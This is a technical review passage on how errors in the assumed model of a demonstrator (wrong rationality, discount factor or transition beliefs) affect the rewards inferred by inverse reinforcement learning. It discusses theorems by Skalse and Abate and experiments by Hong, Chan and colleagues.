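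A learner that assumes f while the data come from g is never wrong by more than ε. When it sees π₂, for example, it infers R₂ or R₃, and the true reward is R₁ or R₄. A learner with the correct model g must choose between R₁ and R₄ when it sees π₂, so it can be wrong by 2ε. The wrong model therefore has a smaller worst-case error than the correct one, which Skalse and Abate call somewhat pathological.

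With exact tolerance, a learner never gains a guarantee by using the wrong model. A weaker lemma holds for ε above zero. If f is ε-robust to misspecification with g, any two rewards that g maps to the same policy are at most 2ε apart, because the reward inferred from that policy under f is within ε of both.

Tolerance is also no longer mutual. In the table, f and g produce the same three policies, and f is ε-robust to misspecification with g. But g is not ε-robust to misspecification with f, because g gives R₁ and R₄ the same policy.

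Only one direction of the composition test still holds. If f is ε-robust to misspecification with g, then g = f∘t for some transformation t that moves no reward by more than ε. The converse fails because the ambiguity of f adds to the distance that t moves a reward. Suppose f gives the same policy to rewards at positions 0 and ε, and a different policy to a reward at 2ε. Let t move the reward at 2ε to ε and leave the other two unchanged. A learner that assumes f may then infer the reward at 0 when the true one is at 2ε. In general, if f meets the ambiguity condition for ε and t moves no reward by more than ε, f is only guaranteed to be 2ε-robust to misspecification with f∘t.

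The lemma about further computation still holds unchanged. If f is not ε-robust to misspecification with g, and every output of g is also an output of f, then computing something else from their outputs cannot make the error tolerable. The lemma on spare detail has no simple counterpart, because it depends on sorting rewards into classes.

### Demonstrators that stay within ε

The full composition test applies again when any two rewards that f maps to the same policy are at distance zero. The Boltzmann and MCE models meet this condition under a STARC distance, because rewards that produce the same policy under either model also order policies the same way. Each model is therefore ε-robust to misspecification with a different demonstrator model g exactly when, for every reward R, g produces the policy that the first model produces for some reward within ε of R.

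Skalse and Abate also describe the transformations that move no reward by more than ε. Each consists of one nudge of limited length, with any amount of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling before and after it. If the nudge turns R into R', its length must satisfy

‖R − R'‖ ≤ ‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin ε) = 2ε√(1 − ε²) · ‖c(R)‖

Here c(R) is the canonical reward with the smallest L2 norm. The published formula has ε/2 in place of ε because the proof leaves out the factor of ½ in the distance. The corrected version holds for ε below 0.5. At ε = 0.1, it allows a change of up to 20% of the norm of c(R), compared with 10% in the published version.

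The demonstrator may act on any reward whose canonical form is within an angle of 2 arcsin ε of the true reward's, or about 11.5° at ε = 0.1. The largest tolerated mistake is therefore proportional to the strength of the demonstrator's preferences. The table applies this to a learner that assumes the exponential formula with β = 1 in the one-state, three-action problem.

| Demonstrator | Distance when the true reward is (1, 0.5, 0) | Smallest ε that covers every reward |
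|---|---|---|
| Exponential formula, β = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Overvalues the second action by a tenth of the gap between best and worst | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Best action 60%, middle 30%, worst 10% | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Follows the model 90% of the time, picks at random otherwise | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Best action 80%, the others 10% each | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Overvalues the second action by 0.2 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Acts as if all rewards were reversed | 1 | 1 |

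A bias of fixed size can reverse a weak preference. If the true reward is (0, −0.1, 0), a demonstrator who overvalues the second action by 0.2 acts on (0, 0.1, 0), which ranks all policies in the opposite order. Random lapses distort the learned reward most when preferences are strong, because they hide how rarely the demonstrator would choose the worse actions on purpose. The learned reward is 0.01 away from the true reward when the true reward is (1, 0.5, 0), and 0.24 away when it is (10, 5, 0). If the gap between the best and worst rewards never exceeds 1, the distance stays below 0.01, so lapses matter little when preferences are mild.

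Confusing the Boltzmann and MCE models also looks less serious when errors are measured by size. Neither model is order-robust to the other, but in the two-branch example, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 that observes an MCE demonstrator with α = 1 always infers a reward within 0.19 of the true one. The same bound holds with the roles swapped. The learner misjudges only the value of reaching each branch, by at most 0.45 times the gap between the two actions there. Errors can be larger in environments with longer chains of decisions.

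A small ε doesn't help the optimality model tolerate errors, because many rewards share the same optimal policies but order the other policies differently. With one state and three actions, the rewards (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0, 0.99) have the same optimal policy but are almost 0.87 apart, so the model tolerates no errors at any ε below 0.87. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment has some threshold below which the model tolerates no errors, except when there is one state and two actions. They don't calculate the threshold but expect it to be large in most environments.

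### Small changes to the observed policy

Ideally, a learner would infer almost the right reward from a demonstrator who behaves almost as the model predicts. This property matters even when the model is right, because a learner with limited data can only approximate the demonstrator's policy.

Skalse and Abate call g a δ-perturbation of f if g differs from f and the policies f(R) and g(R) are within δ of each other for every reward R. They call f ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to misspecification with every δ-perturbation that produces only policies f can also produce. They prove that this holds exactly when f maps any two rewards more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart.

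If the learner's model f has this separating property and the demonstrator follows g, a δ-perturbation of f, the learner's error is at most ε. When f(R₁) = g(R₂), the learner may infer R₁ although the true reward is R₂. But g(R₂) is within δ of f(R₂), so f(R₁) is too, and the separating property then guarantees that R₁ and R₂ are within ε of each other. If f lacks the property, some pair of rewards more than ε apart has policies within δ of each other. A demonstrator who swaps these two policies and otherwise follows f is a δ-perturbation of f, and the learner mistakes each reward for the other, an error greater than ε.

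No continuous model has this property for any ε below 1 and any positive δ, if we measure the difference between policies by the L2 norm. Multiplying a reward and its negative by a small positive number brings both close to zero, so a continuous model gives them almost the same policy, even though they order all policies in opposite ways. The Boltzmann and MCE models are both continuous.

With one state, three actions and β = 1, the numbers are:

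| Reward | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0, −0.01) | 0.3367 | 0.3333 | 0.3300 |
| (−0.01, 0, 0.01) | 0.3300 | 0.3333 | 0.3367 |

The probabilities differ by less than 0.007 per action, but the rewards are at distance 1. In about 40% of samples of 1,000 choices from a demonstrator with the first reward, the third action appears more often than the first. Even after 60,000 choices, the difference between their frequencies is only about two standard errors from zero.

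### Excluding demonstrators who barely care

The demonstrator in this example is nearly indifferent because the rewards are very close to zero. Skalse and Abate agree that such rewards are unlikely, but they show that the failure remains if the learner considers only rewards above a certain L2 norm. Adding 100 to each reward in the example gives (100.01, 100, 99.99) and (99.99, 100, 100.01). Both have a norm of about 173, but the behaviour is unchanged and the rewards are still at distance 1. In larger environments, shaping can increase a reward's norm in the same way without strengthening the demonstrator's preferences.

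Requiring the canonical reward c(R) to have a minimum length excludes these cases, because c removes shaping and redistribution. For weak preferences in the three-action problem, an error in the observed policy changes the inferred reward by about three times the size of the error. To keep the distance below 0.1, the error in the policy must therefore stay below about 7% of the length of c(R).

The learner needs an upper limit on the length of c(R) as well as a minimum, because a demonstrator with very strong preferences almost always takes the best action and reveals little about the others. For example, the rewards (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5) are 0.5 apart, but their policies differ by less than 0.007 per action.

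With both limits, the Boltzmann and MCE models become robust to small perturbations. The canonical rewards between the two limits form a closed and bounded set. For pairs of these rewards at least ε apart, the distance between their policies varies continuously and is never zero, so it has a positive minimum. Any δ below that minimum works. The limits alone don't give the size of δ, which may be tiny if the limits are far apart.

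These limits apply to the reward as a whole, so the demonstrator may still be nearly indifferent in some states. In the two-branch example, the Boltzmann learner that learned from the entropy-maximising demonstrator got the weak preference in s0 wrong and the strong one in s_L right. The reward it inferred was therefore only 0.12 from the true one, even though the wrong plan was best under that reward.

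Another option is to give up continuity. The scale-free Boltzmann model described earlier divides β by the largest gap between optimal Q-values, so every demonstrator has equally clear preferences. The same argument about smallest values shows that this model is robust to small perturbations, without any limits on the reward. But its policies form only a thin subset of all policies, so a policy estimated from data will almost never fit the model exactly, and the learner would need a rule for choosing the nearest policy that does.

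### A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities

The exact theorems about a wrong γ or τ don't determine how large the error in the learned reward can be. Under the same conditions, Skalse and Abate prove that the learner's model is not ε-robust to such a mistake for any ε below 0.5, however small the mistake.

A learner that ignored the data and always returned a reward of zero would be at most 0.5 from the true reward. The error bound for a learner with a slightly wrong γ or τ can't be lower than 0.5.

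The bound comes from a stronger result about the set of rewards that fit a given policy. Skalse and Abate define the diameter of this set as the supremum of the distances between its rewards. They prove that if γ or τ changes at all between learning and use, every such set has diameter 1, the maximum possible, in the new environment.

For the discount factor, the proof again adds a multiple k of a shaping reward S to the true reward R. This leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged but affects the ordering of policies at a different γ. As k grows, the S term dominates both R + kS and R − kS, so the two rewards order policies in nearly opposite ways. For a change in τ, redistribution provides a suitable S.

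The bound of 0.5 follows from the same two cases as the exact theorem. If the γ in the distance differs from the learner's, the learner's model fails the ambiguity condition for every ε below 1. If it matches the learner's but differs from the demonstrator's, two rewards at distance 1 can produce the same behaviour, so by the 2ε lemma no model can be ε-robust to this demonstrator for ε below 0.5.

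For Boltzmann learners, the result is worse than the theorem states. In the two-branch example, let both actions in s_L give 1, so that only the choice between left and right matters. Suppose again that the demonstrator has γ = 0.89, that the learner assumes 0.9, and that shaping with Φ(s_R) = −10 makes going right better by 0.01 at γ = 0.9. The learner still infers that left is better, by 0.089. The learned reward therefore ranks all policies in the reverse of their true order, and its distance from the true reward is 1.

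In any environment with non-trivial transitions, a Boltzmann learner with the wrong γ can infer a reward that orders policies in almost the opposite way to the true reward. The learner infers −S from some policy, and some reward R leads the demonstrator to that policy. The demonstrator behaves the same way if the true reward is R + kS, so the learner still infers −S. As k grows, R + kS comes closer to ordering policies in the opposite way to −S. No error bound ε below 1 therefore holds for this learner. The same argument applies to MCE learners, and a similar one applies to errors in τ.

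A small error in τ can also do this much damage only if rewards are large. Suppose that going left leads the demonstrator to s_R 1% of the time, while the learner assumes that it always leads to s_L. A reward of −1 for arriving in s_L and 99 for arriving in s_R by going left averages zero for the demonstrator, so it doesn't affect their behaviour. If left always leads to s_L, the same reward makes going left worse by 1.

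### Worst cases over all rewards

A single pair of rewards is enough to violate ε-robustness, even if the learner would do well with almost every other pair. The extreme examples above depend on rewards that nearly cancel each other. They would be impossible if every reward in the two-branch example were between −1 and 1, with 0 in the final state. Discounting with 0.89 instead of 0.9 would then change the value of each plan by at most 0.01, and so the advantage of going left by at most 0.02. The 1% chance of ending up in s_R would change that advantage by at most 0.04. With either error, a learner that knows β would still choose the better branch whenever its advantage exceeds the corresponding bound.

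The distance can be 1 even when the size of the reward is limited, because a tiny error can still reverse the demonstrator's preferences if they are all tiny. Guaranteeing a small distance also requires a lower limit on the strength of those preferences, as it did for small changes to the policy. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards to remove the pairs that cause this problem, but they note that the true reward must then be in the restricted set, which may be hard to ensure.

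The definition of ε-robustness can be restricted to any set of rewards, which makes probabilistic statements possible. Suppose we know how likely each reward is to be the true one, and choose a set that contains the true reward with probability at least 95%. If the learner returns a reward from this set whenever one fits the data, and its model is ε-robust on the set, then the learned reward is within ε of the true one with probability at least 95%. For example, the set might contain all sufficiently simple rewards, provided that the demonstrator's reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple explanations.

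The negative theorems for γ and τ assume that any reward is possible, so they don't settle whether a learner with a slightly wrong γ would usually do well on a restricted set of rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan measure errors by the L2 distance, assume that a single reward fits the data best, and obtain more favourable bounds.

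## What the theorems assume, and what experiments with wrong models show

Skalse and Abate's theorems assume unlimited data, finitely many states and actions, and a demonstrator whose policy fits the learner's model. They also require a correct result for every possible reward function. This requirement is the easiest to relax, because people who use IRL usually already know something about the reward.

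### Ruling out some rewards

Researchers often consider only rewards that depend on the state and the action, or rewards that are weighted sums of a few features, such as the time and cost of a train journey. Skalse and Abate define tolerance on a smaller set of rewards by applying the four conditions only to rewards in that set. They prove that if a model tolerates a demonstrator on the smaller set, then on the full set it tolerates some demonstrator who behaves the same way for every reward in the smaller set. (The model must meet the ambiguity condition on the full set.)

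Restricting the set of possible rewards doesn't add new kinds of tolerable behaviour. But the demonstrator's behaviour then matters only for rewards in the set, so an error that isn't tolerated because of a few unusual rewards can become harmless once those rewards are excluded.

The table shows whether a Boltzmann learner in the two-branch example always finds the right optimal policies when the demonstrator differs from the learner's model in one respect. The learner is given β, assumes γ = 0.9 and correctly assumes that going left always leads to s_L.

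| Rewards considered possible | Demonstrator has γ = 0.5 | Demonstrator thinks left leads to s_R 20% of the time | Demonstrator thinks left leads to the final state 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No | No | No |
| Any that depend only on the state and action | No | No | No |
| One weight for a, one for both actions in s_R, one for going right | No | No | No |
| One weight for a, one for both actions in s_R | Yes | Yes | No |

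In the last row, both possible payments arrive at the same time. A demonstrator with γ = 0.5 cares less about the difference between them but never prefers the smaller one. The learner still gets the ordering wrong. With the original reward, it estimates the break-even error rate as 5.6% instead of 10%. If going right can also bring an immediate payment, impatience can change the demonstrator's choice and the failure returns.

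Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action doesn't help because, as noted earlier, shaping and averaging over next states can together turn one such reward into another. In the example, the changed reward could be −0.18 for going left, −0.9 for going right, 1.9 for both actions in s_R, and still 1 and 0 in s_L. A demonstrator who thinks that left leads to s_R 20% of the time behaves the same way under this reward as under the original. Since left always leads to s_L, going left is really worth 0.72 and going right 0.81, so the best plan is now to go right.

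Sparse rewards are zero almost everywhere. Skalse and Abate give the extreme case, in which only one move has a nonzero reward, and note that a wrong discount factor γ may then be harmless because γ no longer affects which policies are optimal. This is true if every action has only one possible outcome, because the agent should then make the rewarded move as soon as possible, or put it off as long as possible if the reward is negative.

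A wrong discount factor can reverse the sign of the inferred reward. Suppose a demonstrator chooses once between a quick route, which reaches a prize of 1 after one step with probability 0.8, and a safe route, which always reaches it after two. With γ = 0.5 the quick route is worth 0.4 and the safe one 0.25, while with γ = 0.9 they are worth 0.72 and 0.81. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the log-odds of it choosing the quick route are 0.15. A learner that assumes the right β but γ = 0.9 can fit these odds with a reward of −1.67 on the prize and zero elsewhere, which would mean the demonstrator wants to avoid the prize.

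A tolerance that holds on the full set of rewards can fail on a smaller set, because the smaller set may contain a reward but not its multiples. So Skalse and Abate go too far in concluding that tolerances carry over to smaller sets and that a restriction doesn't change the problem significantly. Suppose the learner knows that both actions in s_R have a reward of exactly 0.9 and has to estimate only the reward for a, which is 0.8. Going right is then the best plan. If the demonstrator has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner would infer a reward of 1.6 for a from the choices in s_L alone and 0.7 from those in s0 alone. The value that makes all the observed choices most likely is about 0.95, so the learner wrongly concludes that left is better.

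Without the extra knowledge, the learner would have inferred 1.6 for a and 1.8 for s_R and ranked every policy correctly. Weighted sums of features with free weights don't cause this problem, but a cap on the size of rewards or a known value for one reward can.

### Preferring likely or simple rewards

A learner may treat some rewards as unlikely instead of impossible. If its model of the demonstrator is robust on a set of likely rewards, the learner will then probably infer an acceptable reward. Skalse and Abate suggest sparse rewards as such a set.

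Under a wrong model, however, choices produced by a sparse reward may have no sparse explanation. Suppose the only true reward is 1 for choosing a, the demonstrator has γ = 0.5, and the learner assumes γ = 0.9 with the correct β = 1. The learner would infer a reward of 1 for a from the choices in s_L, but 0.56 from those in s0. No reward on a single move fits both sets of choices, but a reward of 1 for a and −0.4 for going left fits them exactly.

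With little data, a Bayesian learner that favours sparse rewards would settle on a reward between 0.56 and 1 for a, which is roughly right. As data accumulate, the evidence outweighs any fixed preference for sparseness, and the learner infers a dislike of going left that the demonstrator doesn't have. A preference for simple rewards can therefore protect against a wrong model only while data are scarce.

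Skalse and Abate call their remarks on priors preliminary. In their 2024 paper, they add that most of their analysis carries over when they generalise the definitions.

### The reward that a model implies

The Boltzmann and MCE models can fit any policy that takes every action with positive probability, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the implied reward is the agent's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes these two rewards and presents a method for computing the implied reward of an MCE demonstrator.

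The method, GenPQR, first estimates the demonstrator's policy by predicting actions from states, which is an ordinary classification problem. It then solves a Bellman equation, for which standard regression methods are enough, and selects the one reward that satisfies a chosen normalisation, such as a reward of zero for a reference action or an average reward of zero in each state. GenPQR also works with continuous actions.

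The finite-sample error bounds have separate terms for the estimated policy and the estimated Q-function. They limit the distance to the implied reward, so they don't limit the gap between that reward and the actual one.

The normalisation can't correct a wrong ordering of policies. GenPQR can use separate data on outcomes, such as medical records, to set the average reward in each state. That may select more meaningful reward values, but all the rewards it selects from order policies the same way.

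A restricted set of rewards can make the model testable. In the example with the known reward of 0.9 in s_R, the two estimates for a, 1.6 and 0.7, contradict each other, so an analyst who compared them would know that something in the model was wrong.

### A worst case with limited data

Skalse and Abate assume that a learner with a large sample behaves much like one with unlimited data. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, start instead from a finite set of demonstrations. Their learner picks the reward parameters θ that make the demonstrations most likely under its model of the demonstrator. They measure the error in the reward by the squared L2 distance between the learned and true parameters, and the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and assumed policies. This divergence is the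 average, over the demonstrator's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one, and it is zero if the two policies are the same.

Their first result is negative. For any environment with continuous actions and any finite data set, they construct a demonstrator who is as close as we like to the learner's model, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the learner's estimate is far from the truth. (They put the squared error at more than half of the largest squared distance between two parameter values. The estimate may lie in the middle of the range, so the argument supports only a quarter.)

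In one example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end of the range they prefer. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, observes a single choice of 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. The actual demonstrator follows the same model unless θ is below 0.001, when numbers in a tiny interval around 1 become a billion times more likely. The observation is therefore strong evidence that θ is close to 0.

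The two models can be arbitrarily close because the interval can be arbitrarily narrow. But then even this demonstrator almost never picks a number inside it, less than about once in 2,000 choices if the KL divergence is below 0.01. Hong and colleagues require only that each observed action has the highest probability density. They acknowledge that such data may be unrepresentative and that the construction may be unlikely in practice.

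With unlimited data, choices this rare would hardly affect the estimate. But the failure that Skalse and Abate found under small perturbations persists with unlimited data, because it comes from demonstrators who barely care which policy they follow.

### A favourable bound

Hong and colleagues' second result is positive. Suppose that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. They call this strong log-concavity. The expected error then satisfies

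E[‖θ_learned − θ_true‖²] ≤ (2/c) · KL

where KL is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits.

The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data, where the learner's average log-likelihood has a single maximum at θ_learned. At a distance D from θ_learned, it is lower by at least cD²/2. No model can give the data a higher average log-likelihood than the demonstrator's own policy does, and at θ_true the learner's model falls short of that policy by exactly the KL divergence. The log-likelihood at θ_true is therefore at most KL below the learner's maximum, which gives cD²/2 ≤ KL. This version of the argument needs the condition only for the learner's model, though Hong and colleagues impose it on the demonstrator too.

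For example, suppose there is one state with two actions and θ is the gap between their rewards. For a Boltzmann model with β = 1 and gaps of up to 2 in either direction, c is about 0.105. If the true gap is 2 and the demonstrator picks at random on 10% of steps, the learner infers 1.68. That is an error of 0.32, and the bound allows 0.35. If gaps can be as large as 5, the factor 2/c rises from 19 to about 300, because a demonstrator with strong preferences almost always makes the same choice.

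Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence when an MCE demonstrator has the wrong transition probabilities or discount. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the mistake, but they can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.89 and 0.9, the bound is 3.6, but the true divergence in the two-branch example with the original reward is about a millionth.

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to this analysis:

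- The L2 distance can be small between rewards that order policies in opposite ways.
- Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false.
- They leave strong log-concavity mostly unexamined.

The first objection is serious when preferences are weak. A bias of 0.2 can reverse a preference of 0.1 and put every policy in the wrong order. In the two-action problem, the KL divergence is then only about 0.005, and the bound still holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures of similarity exist and suggest them for future work.

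The second objection is more about the bound's scope. Strong log-concavity implies that a single reward fits best, so the bound covers only sets in which no two rewards differ just by shaping. Economists create such sets whenever they normalise rewards. The bound doesn't contradict the theorems about a wrong γ, because their proofs depend on pairs of rewards that differ just by shaping, which strong log-concavity excludes.

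The third objection seems right to me. Hong and colleagues show that the condition fails in a simple 3×3 grid, where the value of going up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the likelihood of θ can have two peaks. Because an optimal Q-value is a maximum over plans, this can happen whenever an action leads to several possible goals. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that nobody notices.

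### Experiments with one unknown parameter

Hong and colleagues tested whether the reward error stays small when the model error is small. Their first environments were three 8×4 grids with a goal, lava and a waypoint where the agent could stop early for a reward of 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, which was 3, from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It assumed that the demonstrator was noisily optimal and had a correct model of the environment. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated the chance of an unintended move or had a discount factor that was too low.

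In all three grids, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. In one grid, the error rose much faster with the demonstrator's misjudgement of the environment than in the others, but the KL divergence also rose faster there. The effect of a mistaken belief on behaviour is therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the mistake.

The second environment was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 candidate values, and each data set had 10,000 observations. Results were similar to those in the grids, both for demonstrators who misjudged the power of their engines and for those who had not finished training.

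Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and used it as the demonstrator. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model was a mixture of a near-optimal policy and the imitation policy. As the share of the imitation policy grew, the reward error fell. The error was bound to be small when the model was the imitation policy alone, because it then matched the demonstrator exactly. The more informative result is that small errors in the model did not increase the reward error much.

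These results fit the classification as a case of restricted rewards. Under the general theorems, inverse reinforcement learning is least robust to a wrong γ or τ, but when the reward has only one unknown parameter, shaping and redistribution can't mislead the learner. The experiments don't show how well a learner with thousands of free parameters would learn from the same demonstrators.

### Irrational demonstrators

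Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many more kinds of error. They simulated the demonstrators, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the answer. Each type of demonstrator followed the Bellman equation with one part changed:

- Some misjudged probabilities, by overestimating their control over random events or by expecting good or bad luck.
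- Some were short-sighted, with a low discount factor, a short planning horizon or hyperbolic discounting.
- Some valued gains and losses unevenly, or cared mainly about the best moment of an experience.
- Some were Boltzmann-rational.

The main test used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and 64 possible rewards. The learner updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule after watching 3, 15 or 30 steps. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so a lower score is better. A learner that ignored the data and considered all 64 rewards equally likely would score log 64 ≈ 4.16.

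When the learner had the correct model, every type of irrational demonstrator except the one that weighs gains and losses unevenly was more informative than a rational one at some level of irrationality. This agrees with the ambiguity results, where an optimal demonstrator reveals less than a Boltzmann-rational one. Chan and colleagues prove this for a problem with one state and two actions. If the first action has a reward of some positive whole number and the second has a reward of zero, a rational demonstrator always picks the first, whatever the number, but how often a Boltzmann-rational one picks it reveals the number.

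They also simulated a driver who wants to merge into a lane with slower traffic, with four possible rewards that differ in how much the driver cares about speed. The learner knew how many steps ahead the driver planned. Without data, its log loss would be log 4 ≈ 1.386.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Share of the best return when a planner optimises the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.939 |
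| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.856 |

The last column comes from a second learning algorithm, which estimates a single reward. The driver who planned furthest ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards, so the learner learned almost nothing about which reward that driver had. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed.

But when the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its log loss could be worse than if it had ignored the data. For example, in a grid with a small reward nearby and a large one further away, a short-sighted demonstrator heads for the small one because the large one is beyond their horizon. A Boltzmann learner infers that the two rewards are almost equal.

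The theorems predict this kind of failure. A demonstrator who overestimates their control in effect has the wrong τ, and the short-sighted demonstrators include some with the wrong γ. The demonstrator who values gains and losses unevenly behaves optimally for a distorted reward, so the composition test applies directly, and the distortion doesn't preserve the ordering of policies. But log loss can grow without limit for a confident wrong answer, and it counts a reward of the wrong scale as an error even if that reward orders all policies correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the learner would have chosen a bad policy.

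On a set of 64 rewards, Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong degree of it. In many cases it still did much better than a Boltzmann learner, as did a learner that confused a low discount factor γ with a short horizon. The classification does not capture this result. Under the exact definition, a learner with a slightly wrong γ fails just like one with a very wrong γ, and even the graded definition gives no useful bound without limits on the reward.

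### Learned models and human data

If every hand-written model of people is wrong, a learner could try to infer the model from data along with the reward. Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They represented the demonstrator's planning as a differentiable planner, a program that a learning algorithm can adjust gradually to fit the data. Learning the planner could lead to a better inferred reward than assuming a wrong one, but differentiable planners are less accurate than exact ones, and the loss from this inaccuracy was much larger than the gain from learning. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle ground between learning from data and assuming known human biases.

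This result lies outside the classification, which compares models and assumes exact computation. But an inaccurate planner is also a wrong behavioural model, because the learner fits rewards to the policies its planner produces. The planner's errors are unlikely to amount to a change of scale, the only error the Boltzmann and MCE models tolerate if the ordering must be right. The same is true of any IRL system that must approximate Q-values, even if its formula for the demonstrator is correct.

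Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents on human and artificial demonstrations. They found that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, so algorithms tested only on artificial demonstrations may perform badly on human ones.

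Skalse and Abate cite this study as evidence that the standard models are misspecified. The study supports that claim, but it measures imitation, not reward recovery. It also doesn't show whether people depart from the models in ways the theorems tolerate, for instance by choosing their best options most often but with frequencies the models don't predict. Until someone measures that, we can't tell which row of the earlier tables describes real demonstrators.

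In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a more recent review from transport research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) discuss models that learn from travellers' routes and daily activities. They warn that a model that reproduces observed routes has not necessarily recovered the travellers' preferences. If the data contain measurement errors, or if some routes were unavailable to a traveller, a flexible reward function can fit the effects as if they were preferences.

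Tran and colleagues therefore grade the evidence by the kind of test that produced it. Testing a model on unseen journeys from the same network checks only its predictions. To test whether it has recovered preferences, researchers need an intervention, such as a new toll or a closed road, or data from simulated travellers whose preferences they know. Tran and colleagues find that evidence from actual interventions and from transfer between networks is still limited.
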